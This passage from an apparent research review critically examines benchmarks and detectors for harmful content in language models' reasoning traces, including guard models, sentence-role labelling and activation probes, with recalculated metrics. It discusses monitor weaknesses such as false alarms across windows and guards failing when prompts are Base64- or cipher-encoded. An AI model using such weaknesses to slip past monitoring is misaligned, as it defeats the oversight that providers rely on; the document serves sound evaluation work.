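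$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(f(A^+,J^+)-f(A^-,J^-)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In the usual form of DPO, *f* increases as the model becomes more likely to write that text than it was at the end of the first stage. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and falls to 0.13 when the matching analysis scores 2 higher.

Disputed traces are useful because they lie near the borders between grades, where a guard makes most of its mistakes. But if the majority vote chose the wrong grade, the preferred and rejected analyses in the pair are swapped, and training pushes the model away from the correct one.

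The second stage still seems to help a great deal. For the 1B model, fine-tuning alone on the same amount of data gave an F1 of 76.8 on traces, and the two stages together gave 86.3. Li and colleagues also report an F1 of 4.2 for the untrained 1B model, but this is not a useful baseline because the model's accuracy was 6.1%, far worse than guessing, so it must usually have failed to return a valid verdict.

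GuardReasoner is a better baseline because it uses the same Llama 3.2 models and also combines fine-tuning with DPO, but was trained on about 127,000 examples of requests and answers. The 3B version averages 80.0 over the test set's four main sources, against 89.6 for ReasoningShield. Training on traces, and on this benchmark's definition of harm, therefore seems to add about 10 points. *GuardTrace-VL* reports a similar 90.2 for ReasoningShield on this test set, and 88.1 for its own guard, which also handles images.

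### How much of the lead comes from the prompt

Li and colleagues write in their abstract that ReasoningShield outperforms GPT-4o by 15.8%. This is the difference between ReasoningShield-3B's F1 of 91.8 on traces from open models and the 76.0 that GPT-4o scored with LlamaGuard-3's prompt. GPT-4o scored 87.8 when they gave it the prompt they had written for ReasoningShield, so the prompt accounts for 11.8 of the 15.8 points.

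| Model | LlamaGuard-3's prompt | ReasoningShield's prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.0 | 87.8 | +11.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80.8 | 89.0 | +8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 | +9.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6 | 73.7 | −7.9 |

A model gives its verdict immediately with LlamaGuard's prompt but analyses the trace first with ReasoningShield's. ReasoningShield's prompt also defines three grades much like those the experts used, so the model has most of their marking scheme. Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-72B with parts of ReasoningShield's prompt removed. F1 was 88.0 with the full prompt, 83.0 without the evaluation guidance and 72.3 without the instructions for analysis, which is lower than the 79.3 Qwen reached with LlamaGuard's prompt.

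Gemma did worse with the longer prompt, which shows that no single prompt is fair to every model. A fairer test would use the best prompt for each model, chosen on separate data, and then compare the models once.

ReasoningShield's remaining lead over GPT-4o is 4 points. About 1,000 of the test traces behind this comparison come from open models, and nearly half of those are unsafe, so 4 points correspond to roughly 40 verdicts. The experts probably disagreed on at least 180 of these traces. The lead may be real, but it is small compared with the number of debatable labels. Because GPT-4o dates from 2024, the result also does not establish that a 3B guard is better than current general-purpose models.

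The 3B model's main advantage is that it uses less memory and time. It needs 6 GB of memory and about 6 seconds per trace, while Qwen2.5-72B with the same prompt needs 135 GB and 55 seconds and scores slightly lower.

The 35.6-point lead over LlamaGuard-4 is harder to interpret because LlamaGuard-4 kept its own prompt and definitions of harm. The lead therefore combines the effects of the prompt, the definitions and the training on traces.

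### Verdicts window by window

If a guard misses harm because it is buried in a long trace, running the guard on short pieces should help. Li and colleagues cut 200 test traces into windows of 100 tokens and counted a trace as unsafe if the guard flagged any window. LlamaGuard-4's F1 rose from 50.7 to 76.7, and WildGuard's from 63.9 to 85.3. ReasoningShield-3B, which received each trace whole, scored 92.5. Splitting the traces closed three quarters of the gap between WildGuard and ReasoningShield-3B without new training, so WildGuard can evidently recognise many harmful passages once most of the surrounding text is removed.

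Splitting a trace into windows can also hide harm. If a boundary fell between the two harmful sentences in the cinema trace, a guard might pass both windows.

False alarms are probably a bigger problem, because they add up over the windows. If a guard wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless windows, independently of each other, the share of safe traces with *k* windows that it wrongly flags is

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

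For a trace of 2,000 tokens, which has 20 windows, this is 18% when *f* is 1%. Li and colleagues report only F1 for the window test, so it is unclear how many of the extra flags were false alarms.

They also argue that judging a trace in windows takes longer than one pass of ReasoningShield, but this depends on the guard. ReasoningShield-3B takes 5.8 seconds because it writes about 260 tokens of analysis and judgement. LlamaGuard-3 takes 0.18 seconds per text by their own measurements, so it could judge about 30 windows, or 3,000 tokens, in the same time. WildGuard takes 1.5 seconds per text, so it could judge only about four windows.

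### Strict and permissive settings

ReasoningShield returns one of three grades, and its user chooses between two alarm settings. The strict setting, which is the default, raises an alarm for both "potentially harmful" and "harmful", while the permissive setting does so only for "harmful". Li and colleagues compared the two settings on answers. On WildGuard's test set, the permissive setting raised precision from 83% to 96% and lowered recall from 88% to 72%. On BeaverTails, precision rose from 82% to 91% and recall fell from 84% to 66%.

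They don't make this comparison on traces, but their figures for each grade are enough to reconstruct it approximately. Accuracy and F1 for a grade together imply how many traces the model assigned to it. The three implied totals add up to 2,199, one fewer than the number of traces in the test set, so the figures almost certainly describe the same verdicts.

| The model's alarm | Traces that count as unsafe | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
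|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Harmful and potentially harmful | 88% | 96% | 92% | 10% |
| Permissive | Harmful and potentially harmful | 89% | 67% | 77% | 6% |
| Permissive | Harmful only | 86% | 99% | 92% | 7% |

The permissive setting suits a provider that worries only about actionable detail, because it catches nearly all of it. It is a poor choice for a provider that also wants to catch partial information. It lowers recall by 29 points and still flags 6% of safe traces, because the model graded more than half of the strict setting's false alarms "harmful".

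Counting "potentially harmful" as unsafe allows Li and colleagues to compare ReasoningShield with guards that output only two labels, but it penalises any guard whose developers defined unsafe differently. A guard that flagged all 628 harmful traces and nothing else would have perfect precision but a recall of only 65% and an F1 of 79. Some of the low scores in these experiments may therefore reflect a different safety policy rather than a failure to detect the relevant content.

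Qwen3Guard has a similar middle grade, "controversial", and its developers report F1 in a strict mode, which counts this grade as unsafe, and a loose mode, which doesn't. For the 8B version, the strict mode scores 91.4 on one set of prompts and 68.9 on another, while the loose mode scores 76.0 and 82.8. The Qwen team's average of 90.0 on English prompts uses whichever mode did better on each set. With one mode throughout, the average would be about 86, below the 87.0 of a competing guard, PolyGuard. The lower average is more realistic, because a provider has to choose a mode before it knows which one suits its traffic. *FlexGuard* (2026) replaces fixed grades with a continuous risk score, so that the user can set the threshold. It also tests guards under three levels of strictness.

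### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

F1 is a poor guide to how a guard will perform on ordinary traffic, because it rises with the share of unsafe items in the test set and ignores safe items correctly left unflagged. In TRACE, where 46% of traces are unsafe, flagging every trace would give an F1 of 63, and six of the 18 guards score lower. Flagging everything is useless, but a provider could at least use some of those six guards because they rarely raise false alarms.

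In one test, Li and colleagues disguised 100 risky traces in five ways, for example by replacing sensitive words or inserting noise, and report an F1 of 93.2 for ReasoningShield-3B on the resulting 500. Since all 500 were risky, a false alarm was impossible, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100. ReasoningShield missed about 13% of the traces, which is a more informative figure than the F1.

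Many guards can output a probability of harm as well as a verdict. An analyst can raise the threshold on this probability until the guard flags at most 1% of safe items, then report the recall at that threshold. This measure does not depend on the prevalence of harmful items, and it describes the guard at a setting that a provider might use.

The choice of decision threshold can reverse the ranking of guards. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to classify prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. When the model reasoned before classifying an item, it caught 76.9% of unsafe items at the default threshold but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught only 13.8% of unsafe items, while the same classifier without reasoning caught 40.0%.

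The cause seems to be overconfidence. In one example, a model's estimate of the probability that a safe request was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. If a guard scores its false alarms as highly as its correct ones, no threshold will separate them. Averaging the scores from both modes may help, and Chegini and colleagues found that a simple combination kept most of the advantages of each.

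Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, found a similar pattern with LeanGuard, a classifier of 395 million parameters that outputs a label without writing any reasoning. Its average F1 is almost the same as that of GuardReasoner-1B (82.9 versus 82.1), but at a false positive rate of 1%, LeanGuard catches 44.8% of unsafe items and GuardReasoner-1B catches only 10.1%.

Na also tested only prompts and answers. LeanGuard's results with 512 tokens of input are encouraging for short texts, but many traces are longer, so it would probably have to check them in windows, and the false alarms from each window would add up. ReasoningShield writes an analysis before it grades a trace and could be overconfident like other reasoning guards. Li and colleagues do not report ReasoningShield's recall at a fixed false positive rate. Its two settings flag about 10% and 6% of safe traces, far above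 1%.

Measuring recall at such a low false-alarm rate requires very accurate labels. ReasoningShield's test set has 1,238 safe traces, so a limit of 1% allows 12 false alarms. Suppose that 25 of these traces (2%) are actually harmful and the experts mislabelled them. A perfect detector would give them the same high scores as other harmful traces. To keep the apparent false alarms down to 12, the analyst would have to set the threshold so high that it excluded about half of the 25 and about half of the correctly labelled harmful traces. The perfect detector's measured recall would then be about 50%. Experts could find most such errors by rereading the few dozen "safe" traces that each detector scores highest.

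## Experiments on locating the harmful passage

When a guard model flags a trace of 3,000 tokens, a reviewer still has to find the two sentences that justify the alarm. Some detectors help by quoting a passage, labelling every sentence or dividing the trace into short parts. These detectors score much lower than guards that judge whole traces. It is hard to tell how much of the gap reflects weaker ability, because a detector can find the harm and still mark different words from the reference annotation.

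### Scoring a marked passage

Suppose the reference for the cinema trace marks sentences 4 to 6, and a detector marks only sentence 6. Everything the detector marks is correct, so its precision is 1. Its recall is 1/3 and its F1 is 0.50 when measured by sentence. When measured by word, it finds 14 of 39, which gives a token F1 of 28/53, or 0.53, and an intersection over union (IoU) of 14/39, or 0.36.

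If both measures count words by position, token F1 is always 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the lower IoU reflects the same performance as the F1 score. Under a rule that requires an IoU of 0.5, this detector would count as having found nothing.

The token F1 that Wu and colleagues use in TRACE ignores position, so a word counts as shared wherever it occurs. The next table gives the token F1 of four possible outputs against sentences 4 to 6.

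| Detector's output | Words | Shared with the reference | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole trace | 92 | 39 | 0.60 |
| Sentence 6 | 14 | 14 | 0.53 |
| Sentence 7, which is harmless | 12 | 5 | 0.20 |
| "An accomplice inside lets the user in without paying" | 9 | 2 | 0.08 |

Sentence 7, about the cinema losing money, scores 0.20 because it shares "the" (twice), "cinema", "and" and "could" with the reference. The last output describes the harmful idea correctly but in different words, and it scores less than half as much. Returning the whole trace scores best here only because the trace is short. Returning a 3,000-word trace would score 0.03.

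### Why the best guard scores 14.9%

Only four of the 18 guards that Wu and colleagues tested output explanations for their verdicts. The evidence scores in this table are token F1, in percent.

| Guard model | Verdict F1 on traces | Evidence, prompts | Evidence, traces | Evidence, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 84.3 | 11.7 | 14.9 | 13.7 |
| Octopus 14B | 80.1 | 9.5 | 14.6 | 13.3 |
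| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 76.6 | 10.5 | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| GPTSafeGuard 20B | 79.6 | 10.7 | 12.6 | 9.9 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that guards are poor at extracting accurate evidence. But they compared exact quotations with evidence taken from the guards' explanations, which paraphrase the trace. In one printed case, YuFeng-XGuard writes that a trace "remains within the scope of general psychological discussion". That sentence would have scored badly whether or not the verdict is right, because it doesn't quote the trace. Most of the gap between 84.3 and 14.9 could therefore come from comparing paraphrases with quotations.

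The scores support this reading. All four guards score higher on traces than on prompts, although a harmful passage should be harder to find in a long trace. Longer quotations would account for the higher scores, since they contain more common words for an explanation to match. The evidence scores also hardly vary. The 0.6B and 8B versions of YuFeng-XGuard differ by almost 8 points on verdicts but by less than 2 on evidence.

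Wrong verdicts account for little of YuFeng-XGuard-8B's low average explanation score. The model misses 13.7% of unsafe traces and flags 15.8% of safe ones, so it misjudges about 15% of all traces. Even if its explanations of those traces all scored zero, the average for the rest would be only 17.5%.

Safe traces could affect the average more. They make up 54% of the set, and the average includes them, although no particular sentence shows that a trace is harmless. The average for unsafe traces is at most 32%, which it would reach if every explanation of a safe trace scored zero. Wu and colleagues do not report the actual figure.

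The number of accepted quotations also affects the score. Wu and colleagues keep the quotations of every labelling model in the majority, so one trace can have up to three sets, and they don't specify how they combine these sets. If the sets are simply joined, a guard that quotes sentence 6 once would get 28/56, or 0.50, when all three models quote that sentence, and 0.53 when one model quotes sentence 4, one sentence 5 and one sentence 6. Scoring the guard against the set that matches best would give 1.00 in both cases.

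The error analysis does not settle which of these effects is largest, because it mostly concerns verdicts. For example, YuFeng-XGuard-8B's F1 on traces falls to 38.9 when the attacker has encoded the prompt in Base64 or a simple cipher. Wu and colleagues print four failures, three of which are wrong verdicts. In one of these, GPTSafeGuard mistakes a general overview of investment products for unqualified financial advice. In the fourth failure, the guard Octopus judges everything correctly but fails to point to the evidence. A single example cannot show how often this happens.

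A fairer test would require each guard to copy the harmful passage, score unsafe traces separately, and report precision and recall instead of only their mean. High precision with low recall would mean that the guard's passages are too short, and low precision with high recall would mean that they are too long. If both were low, the guard would probably be looking in the wrong place. Wu and colleagues could already compare the guards with people, because people copied out evidence for 1,000 items when they checked the labels. If those passages also scored 30% against the models' quotations, a guard that scored 30% would be doing as well as a person.

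In their check of 200 traces, Li and colleagues used a much more lenient standard, under which an explanation passed if reviewers found at least one genuinely risky element in it. ReasoningShield-3B's explanations passed for 89% of risky traces. The 89% and the 14.9% both describe explanations in a model's own words, but the difference between them is very weak evidence of which model finds harm better.

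### Sixteen roles for every sentence

HarmThoughts avoids the boundary problem by splitting the reasoning trace into sentences in advance. A detector then assigns each sentence one of 16 roles, such as task decomposition or risk acknowledgement. Kakkar and colleagues tested four general-purpose models, with and without labelled examples in the prompt, and scored them against Claude's labels. The last column of the table is recalculated from their figures. It uses the 56,536 sentences in the largest run as the total and counts every missing sentence as an error.

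| Model | Examples | Sentences scored | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy with missing sentences as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 54,208 | 0.56 | 70% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 52,358 | 0.51 | 68% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | yes | 37,099 | 0.53 | 69% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | no | 56,039 | 0.41 | 60% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | yes | 56,301 | 0.41 | 63% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | yes | 56,536 | 0.40 | 62% | 62% |

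When the prompt included examples, 34% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's replies could not be parsed, often because the model refused to process harmful text. Kakkar and colleagues left these replies out of the score, so examples appear to raise its accuracy from 60% to 69%, nearly as good as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. If missing sentences count as errors, examples lower its accuracy from 59% to 46%. These failures are unlikely to be random, since the model presumably refuses most often on the worst traces, which are the most important to catch. A provider could treat a refusal as an alarm, but the reviewer would then have to find the passage without the model's help.

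The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro are also missing about 2,300 sentences. Unparseable replies account for only about a third of these, and Kakkar and colleagues do not explain the rest.

They also fine-tuned smaller models on Claude's labels. Llama 3.2 3B reached a macro-F1 of 0.64 and an accuracy of 77%, and the 1B version reached 0.62 and 76%. BERT, a much older and smaller model, reached 0.48 and 61%. GPT-4o had a lower macro-F1 than BERT (0.41) but a higher accuracy (63%). The two measures can rank models differently because macro-F1 gives rare roles as much weight as common ones. Always answering "domain knowledge", the most common role, would give a macro-F1 of 0.035 and an accuracy of 39%.

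The 3B model's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.64 to 0.56, is less certain than it looks. The sentence counts contradict Kakkar and colleagues' statement that they evaluated prompted and fine-tuned models on the same test set. They scored the prompted models on up to 56,536 of the 56,931 sentences, nearly all of those outside the traces used as examples. The fine-tuned models must have been tested on a smaller, held-out part, whose size the paper does not give, or their test would have included their own training data. If that part was a fifth of the dataset, it contained about 60 sentences of refusal suppression, and the F1 for that role counts for one sixteenth of the result. Kakkar and colleagues could fix the comparison without running Gemini again by rescoring its existing replies on the held-out traces alone.

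It is also unclear how much context each model had. Kakkar and colleagues list as a limitation that their baselines treat each sentence independently, but the prompt template in the appendix they refer to contains the request and every sentence of a trace. If the prompted models used that template, they could check whether "This is illegal" comes before a refusal or before a method, while the fine-tuned models would have to guess. The 3B model's lead would then be either more impressive or a sign that it had learned Claude's habits.

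### Which roles a model is likely to confuse

Kakkar and colleagues do not publish a confusion matrix, which would show how often a model mistakes one role for another. The best available guide to likely confusions is their instructions to annotators and to Claude, which contain rules for the pairs of roles that are easiest to mix up. The sentences below, invented for the cinema case, illustrate some of these rules.

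| Sentence | Role | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|
| Perhaps the user wants to do this as a dare. | Intent assessment (neutral) | Intent rationalisation |
| It is surely only a dare, so I can help. | Intent rationalisation (harmful) | Intent assessment |
| Wait, do side exits really open from the inside? | Harmful verification (harmful) | Intent assessment |
| The side exit has an alarm, so use the staff door. | Challenge engineering (harmful) | Domain knowledge |
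| Leave with the crowd so that nobody notices. | Obfuscation (harmful) | Domain knowledge |

The last two confusions don't matter to someone who only wants to find the harm, because every role involved is harmful. The first three can cause a harmful sentence to be labelled neutral, or a neutral one to be labelled harmful. Claude's prompt has eight rules for separating pairs of roles, and five of them separate a harmful role from one that is not. A macro-F1 over 16 roles penalises all these confusions in the same way, so it can't show how many errors would mislead a reviewer. The results on merged roles, covered with the experiments on activations, help show this.

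The prompt has a separate rule for labelling sentences that begin with "Wait". The role is intent assessment if the model is rereading the request, harmful verification if it is checking its own claim, and challenge engineering if it has met an obstacle. The prompt adds that Claude should not choose harmful verification by default, which suggests that it had been doing so. The human-labelled examples do not always follow the rule. In two of them, the model interrupts itself to recall what the user asked for, but one is labelled filler and the other intent assessment, so a detector can't learn the distinction from them.

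### No ordinary traces

HarmThoughts contains only traces that ReasoningShield's labelling models graded harmful or potentially harmful, and 69% of its sentences have a harmful role. A detector that labelled every sentence harmful would have a precision of 69% and an F1 of 82%. The dataset has 17,702 sentences in neutral and safety-preserving roles, so it can be used to measure a false positive rate, but only for harmless sentences inside harmful traces.

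The false positive rate could be much worse on ordinary traces. "First, I should outline the steps" has a harmful role when the steps lead to a crime, and every such sentence in HarmThoughts comes from a harmful or potentially harmful trace. But a model solving an equation writes the same thing, and also checks its own claims. A detector trained on HarmThoughts has few examples showing that planning and checking are usually harmless, so it may well flag them everywhere. Even a false positive rate of 1% per sentence would produce at least one false alarm in 43% of harmless traces of average length (56 sentences), if the errors were independent. Running the fine-tuned 3B model on a few hundred traces about mathematics or cooking would show how serious the problem is, and would need almost no expert labeling.

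### SafeRBench's short functional units

A sentence is often too short to have a clear purpose of its own. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, instead had GPT-4o divide each trace into what they call micro-thought chunks, each of which is the smallest stretch with a single purpose and may be several sentences long. GPT-4o received the request and the whole trace, copied out every chunk unchanged and gave it one of six labels:

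- inferring the user's intent
- pointing out a violation of a law or norm
- directly harmful content
- turning the request into a safe one
- referring to an outside source
- other.

The traces come from 19 reasoning models that answered 1,128 harmful requests. Gao and colleagues then calculate each trace's risk density, the share of its tokens in chunks labelled harmful. This locates the harm and measures how much there is, but the result depends on where GPT-4o divides the trace into chunks. If it grouped sentences 5 and 6 of the cinema trace into one harmful chunk, the risk density, counted in words, would be 24/92, or 26%. If that chunk also included the planning in sentence 4, the density would be 42%.

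Some printed examples are debatable. In a trace about secretly diverting a river, one chunk labelled as directly harmful is a warning that "even small streams can cause erosion or flooding if redirected". This would not help anyone divert a river. Under the instructions, GPT-4o should merge neighbouring chunks with the same label unless their purpose really changes, yet one example has a long run of separate harmful chunks about stealing bank details. Splitting them does not alter the risk density, but it affects any measure that counts chunks.

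Gao and colleagues compared GPT-4o with people twice. In the first comparison, 35 people each answered 100 questions, 20 of them about the chunks. Their answers matched GPT-4o's labels 89.43% of the time, which corresponds to 626 of 700 answers. If all 700 were independent, the 95% interval would be 87% to 92%, but it should be wider if several people received the same questionnaire, as the appendix suggests. The appendix calls the participants experts, but they only had to work or study in artificial intelligence and be at least partway through a bachelor's degree. They chose from a list of labels, so this comparison seems to test the labels and not where GPT-4o split the text.

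The same study reports 98.86% agreement on how risky the answers were. This does not show that answers are easier to judge than chunks, because participants only had to decide whether one answer was riskier than another. A guess would be right about half the time on that task, but much less often on the task of choosing among several chunk labels.

The second comparison did test the cuts. Three experts independently divided and labelled 200 traces, and their consensus became the reference.

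| Method | F1 for boundaries | Label accuracy | Kappa with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.912 | 0.894 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.885 | 0.821 | 0.768 |
| Better of two BERT models | 0.456 | 0.314 | 0.269 |

This is the best evidence in these three benchmarks that a language model can divide a trace roughly where people would. Gao and colleagues make the stronger claim that GPT-4o's segmentation is comparable to expert consensus, but they don't report how well the three experts agreed with one another before settling on a consensus, which they would need to support it. They also don't define how close a boundary must be to count as a match, or how they compare labels when the chunks differ. A chunk matches only if both its boundaries do, so about 83% of chunks would match if boundary errors are independent. If the label accuracy covers only those chunks, GPT-4o would get both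 the boundaries and the label right for about 74% of all chunks.

Gao and colleagues also write that risk is concentrated near the end of a trace, and they recommend stronger controls there. Their evidence is that models with a high risk density have a low "trajectory coherence", a score for how closely the risk in a trace matches the risk of the answer. But the score can fall for reasons unrelated to position. By their formula, ten harmful chunks followed by an answer of medium risk score 0.63, while ten safe chunks followed by a harmless answer score 0.83. In the trace about bank details, harmful content begins in the second chunk. GPT-4o has labelled every chunk in order, so Gao and colleagues could test their claim by counting how many of the harmful chunks fall in the last quarter of each trace.

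## Detection from a model's internal activations

As a language model processes text, it turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters has 4,096 of these numbers per token at each of its 32 layers. A probe uses the activations to classify the text, and it adds almost no computation because the model produces them anyway. But a probe needs access to the model's internals, so only the provider or someone who runs an open-weight model can use one.

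Some probes classify each sentence of a trace by its function, which is close to finding harmful text. Others predict whether the final answer will be harmful, which is a separate task.

### One vector for each sentence

Kakkar and colleagues trained probes on the HarmThoughts sentences, with Claude's labels, using activations from four open reasoning models. They ran the request and the whole trace through the model once. At every layer they recorded the output of the attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and of the component that then processes each token separately. They also recorded the residual stream, the running total to which both components add. For a sentence of *m* tokens, they averaged the activations $a_t$ at one layer and component:

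$$h=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}a_t$$

This average also reflects the request and the earlier part of the trace, so "This is illegal" gets a different vector after a refusal than after a description of a method. It cannot reflect later sentences, because these models process text from left to right. Claude could use the later sentences when it labelled the trace, so a probe has less information than Claude did when a sentence's role depends on what follows.

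The simplest method is difference of means. For each role *b*, it subtracts the average vector of all other sentences from the average vector of the sentences with that role:

$$v_b=\bar h_b-\bar h_{\text{not }b}$$

Suppose a vector had only two numbers, and harmful sentences averaged (2, 4) while the others averaged (1, 0). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (1, 4). This method relies mostly on the second number because its averages differ more. If that number also varies a lot within each group, for example with sentence length, it is a poor indicator of whether any single sentence is harmful.

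A linear probe can learn to discount such a number. It is a logistic regression,

$$P(b\mid h)=\sigma(w_b\cdot h+c_b)$$

where σ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the weights $w_b$ and the constant $c_b$ until sentences with role *b* get high probabilities and other sentences get low ones.

A recursive feature machine first predicts each new vector's label from the labels of nearby vectors. It then measures which directions affect its predictions most, stretches the space so that differences along those directions count for more, and refits the classifier. After several rounds, the most stretched direction is the most informative one. Kakkar and colleagues kept only this direction, so their test does not use the full classifier's ability to learn curved boundaries.

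To label a sentence, they scored it against all 16 directions and chose the role with the highest score:

$$s_b=\frac{h\cdot v_b}{\lVert v_b\rVert}$$

For the linear probe, $v_b$ is the weight vector $w_b$. The score omits the constant $c_b$, which corrects for how common a role is and for anything all activations share. Without it, some roles' scores can be too high on every sentence, so the results may understate how much information the activations contain.

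### Sixteen roles, then two groups

The table gives the range over the four models. The last row shows the calculated result for a baseline that always lists the five most common roles in the same order, assuming the test set has the same mix of roles as the full dataset.

| Method | Macro-F1 | Correct role ranked first | Correct role in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.46 to 0.50 | 62% to 67% | 97% to 98% |
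| Difference of means | 0.30 to 0.42 | 34% to 55% | 75% to 87% |
| Recursive feature machine | 0.25 to 0.38 | 46% to 53% | 85% to 91% |
| Same five roles every time | 0.04 | 39% | 80% |

Kakkar and colleagues take the high top-five accuracy as a sign that the activations contain useful information even when the first choice is wrong. The linear probes' 97% supports this, but it is less impressive against a baseline of 80%. On OpenThinker-7B, difference of means does worse than the baseline for both the first choice (34%) and the top five (75%). The missing constant could explain this, since a role with a built-in advantage would push the correct role down the list.

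The linear probes score lower than the best text-based detectors on the same labels, Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.56) and a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B (0.64), although the test sets may differ. The probes' scores for the four models are too close for the differences to be interpreted. If the QwQ-32B probe used only that model's traces, and a fifth of them were held out for testing, the test set had about seven sentences labeled as refusal suppression, and the F1 for that label makes up a sixteenth of the overall score.

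Kakkar and colleagues then merged the 16 roles into six groups, then three, then two (harmful and safe). With two groups, difference of means and recursive feature machines reach a macro-F1 of 0.70 to 0.80, and linear probes reach about 0.85. Kakkar and colleagues conclude that results on coarse labels exaggerate how well detectors work. But part of the drop in scores from two labels to 16 comes from how macro-F1 is calculated. Guessing labels at their natural frequencies gives an expected macro-F1 of about 0.50 with two labels but only 0.06 with 16. Linear probes close about 70% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score with two labels, and about 45% with 16. Fine labels are therefore harder, but the difference is smaller than in the raw scores.

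The two-group result matters more to a reviewer looking for harm. A probe would get a macro-F1 of 0.85 if it misclassified about 13% of the sentences in each group. In an average HarmThoughts trace of 56 sentences, it would miss about five of the 39 harmful sentences and wrongly flag about two of the other 17. If the same error rate held for ordinary traces, it would wrongly flag about seven sentences in a harmless trace of that length. The harmful group also includes sentences that only plan or justify, so even a probe with a perfect score would not isolate the text a reader could misuse.

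*Annotating the Chain-of-Thought* (Menke, Tan and Kamioka, 2025) labels the steps of reasoning traces with 20 behaviours. According to Kakkar and colleagues, its dataset consists mainly of traces from models that behave safely, includes few harmful behaviours, and draws on a small number of models. The dataset also allows several labels per step. A single sentence can show two behaviours. In "I should refuse, but I will work out how it could be done anyway", the model both recognises a risk and overrides it. Kakkar and colleagues nevertheless object that multiple labels mix up distinct behaviours. Multiple labels also require a separate yes-or-no probe and threshold for each behaviour, instead of one probe that picks the behaviour with the highest score.

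HarmThoughts lacks safe traces, so researchers could check its probes for false alarms by running them on the mostly safe traces from Menke, Tan and Kamioka. People would first need to mark any harmful sentences in those traces, because a model that refuses a request may still have written out a method for it in its reasoning.

### Choosing the best layer

Kakkar and colleagues report each method's best score across layers and components. They describe a training set and a test set but no validation set. If they chose the layer and component by test score, the reported results are somewhat too high, because the best of many scores is usually partly due to luck.

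A model with 32 layers and three components offers 96 choices. If all 96 were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard error of 1 point, the best would look about 2.5 points better than it is. Detectors that use neighbouring layers make similar mistakes, so the actual overestimate is smaller, probably a point or two with thousands of test sentences. That is too little to explain why linear probes do better than the other two methods.

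The same search on a small expert-labelled sample would be much riskier. If correlations within traces reduce 691 sentences to the equivalent of 111 independent ones, a detector with 80% accuracy has a standard error of nearly 4 points, and the accuracy of the best of 96 settings could be overestimated by more than 9 points. Researchers can prevent this by choosing the layer on a third set of traces. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) avoid choosing a layer by training a small classifier on each of several layers and another that combines their outputs. They found that this did at least as well as single-layer probes.

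### Directions at right angles

Kakkar and colleagues also compared the directions for different roles by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. In QwQ-32B, the recursive feature machine's directions for refusal suppression and risk acknowledgement are almost at right angles, as are those for domain knowledge and obfuscation. They conclude that the model represents these behaviours separately.

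This is weak evidence, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically about 0.016 above or below zero. Two directions fitted to pure noise would therefore look just as distinct. Right angles also don't mean that a probe can distinguish the roles in practice. The same method on the same model has a macro-F1 of only 0.33.

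The result is evidence against the possibility that the method finds a single "harm" direction and returns it for every harmful role. If it did, the directions for domain knowledge and obfuscation would be nearly identical.

A better test is to fit the same direction on different samples and check whether the results agree. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, did this for directions that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The similarity between directions fitted on five random splits was above 0.97 at every layer. Such a direction is clearly not noise, but it could still track something that accompanies harm, such as a style of writing. To find out whether the model uses the direction, researchers would have to change the activations along it and check whether the model behaves differently.

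### Predicting the final answer from the trace

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, trained probes to predict whether a model would refuse a harmful request or comply. They cut each trace after every sentence and had the model answer from that point. Each benchmark's own automated evaluator labelled the answers. The probe was a logistic regression on the last layer's activations at the end of the last sentence before the cut, compressed to 50 numbers.

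The next table shows their results on prompts from the StrongReject benchmark. The text column gives the best score among a prompted GPT-4.1-nano, a fine-tuned classifier, and StrongReject's evaluator applied to the trace. F1 is computed with safe answers as the positive class. PR-AUC summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, so it does not depend on the choice of threshold.

| Model | F1, probe | F1, text | PR-AUC, probe | PR-AUC, text |
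|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| s1.1-14B | 54.8 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| s1.1-32B | 75.1 | 66.6 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

The probe beats text-based monitors by F1 on all five models, which supports Chan and colleagues' conclusion that it does so consistently. By PR-AUC, however, it clearly wins on only two models, roughly ties on two and loses by 7 points on R1-Distill-Llama-8B. On the three models where it doesn't clearly win by PR-AUC, its lead in F1 probably comes largely from a better threshold. StrongReject's usual threshold may be wrong for traces because its developers built the evaluator to judge answers.

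The fairest text-based comparison is ModernBERT, a classifier that Chan and colleagues trained on the same task. It scored an F1 of 43.6 on s1.1-7B, far below the probe. But the paper reports identical ModernBERT results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, including the margins of error, so at least one set is probably a copying mistake. Chan and colleagues also tried to fine-tune GPT-4.1, but OpenAI's moderation policy blocked the training data.

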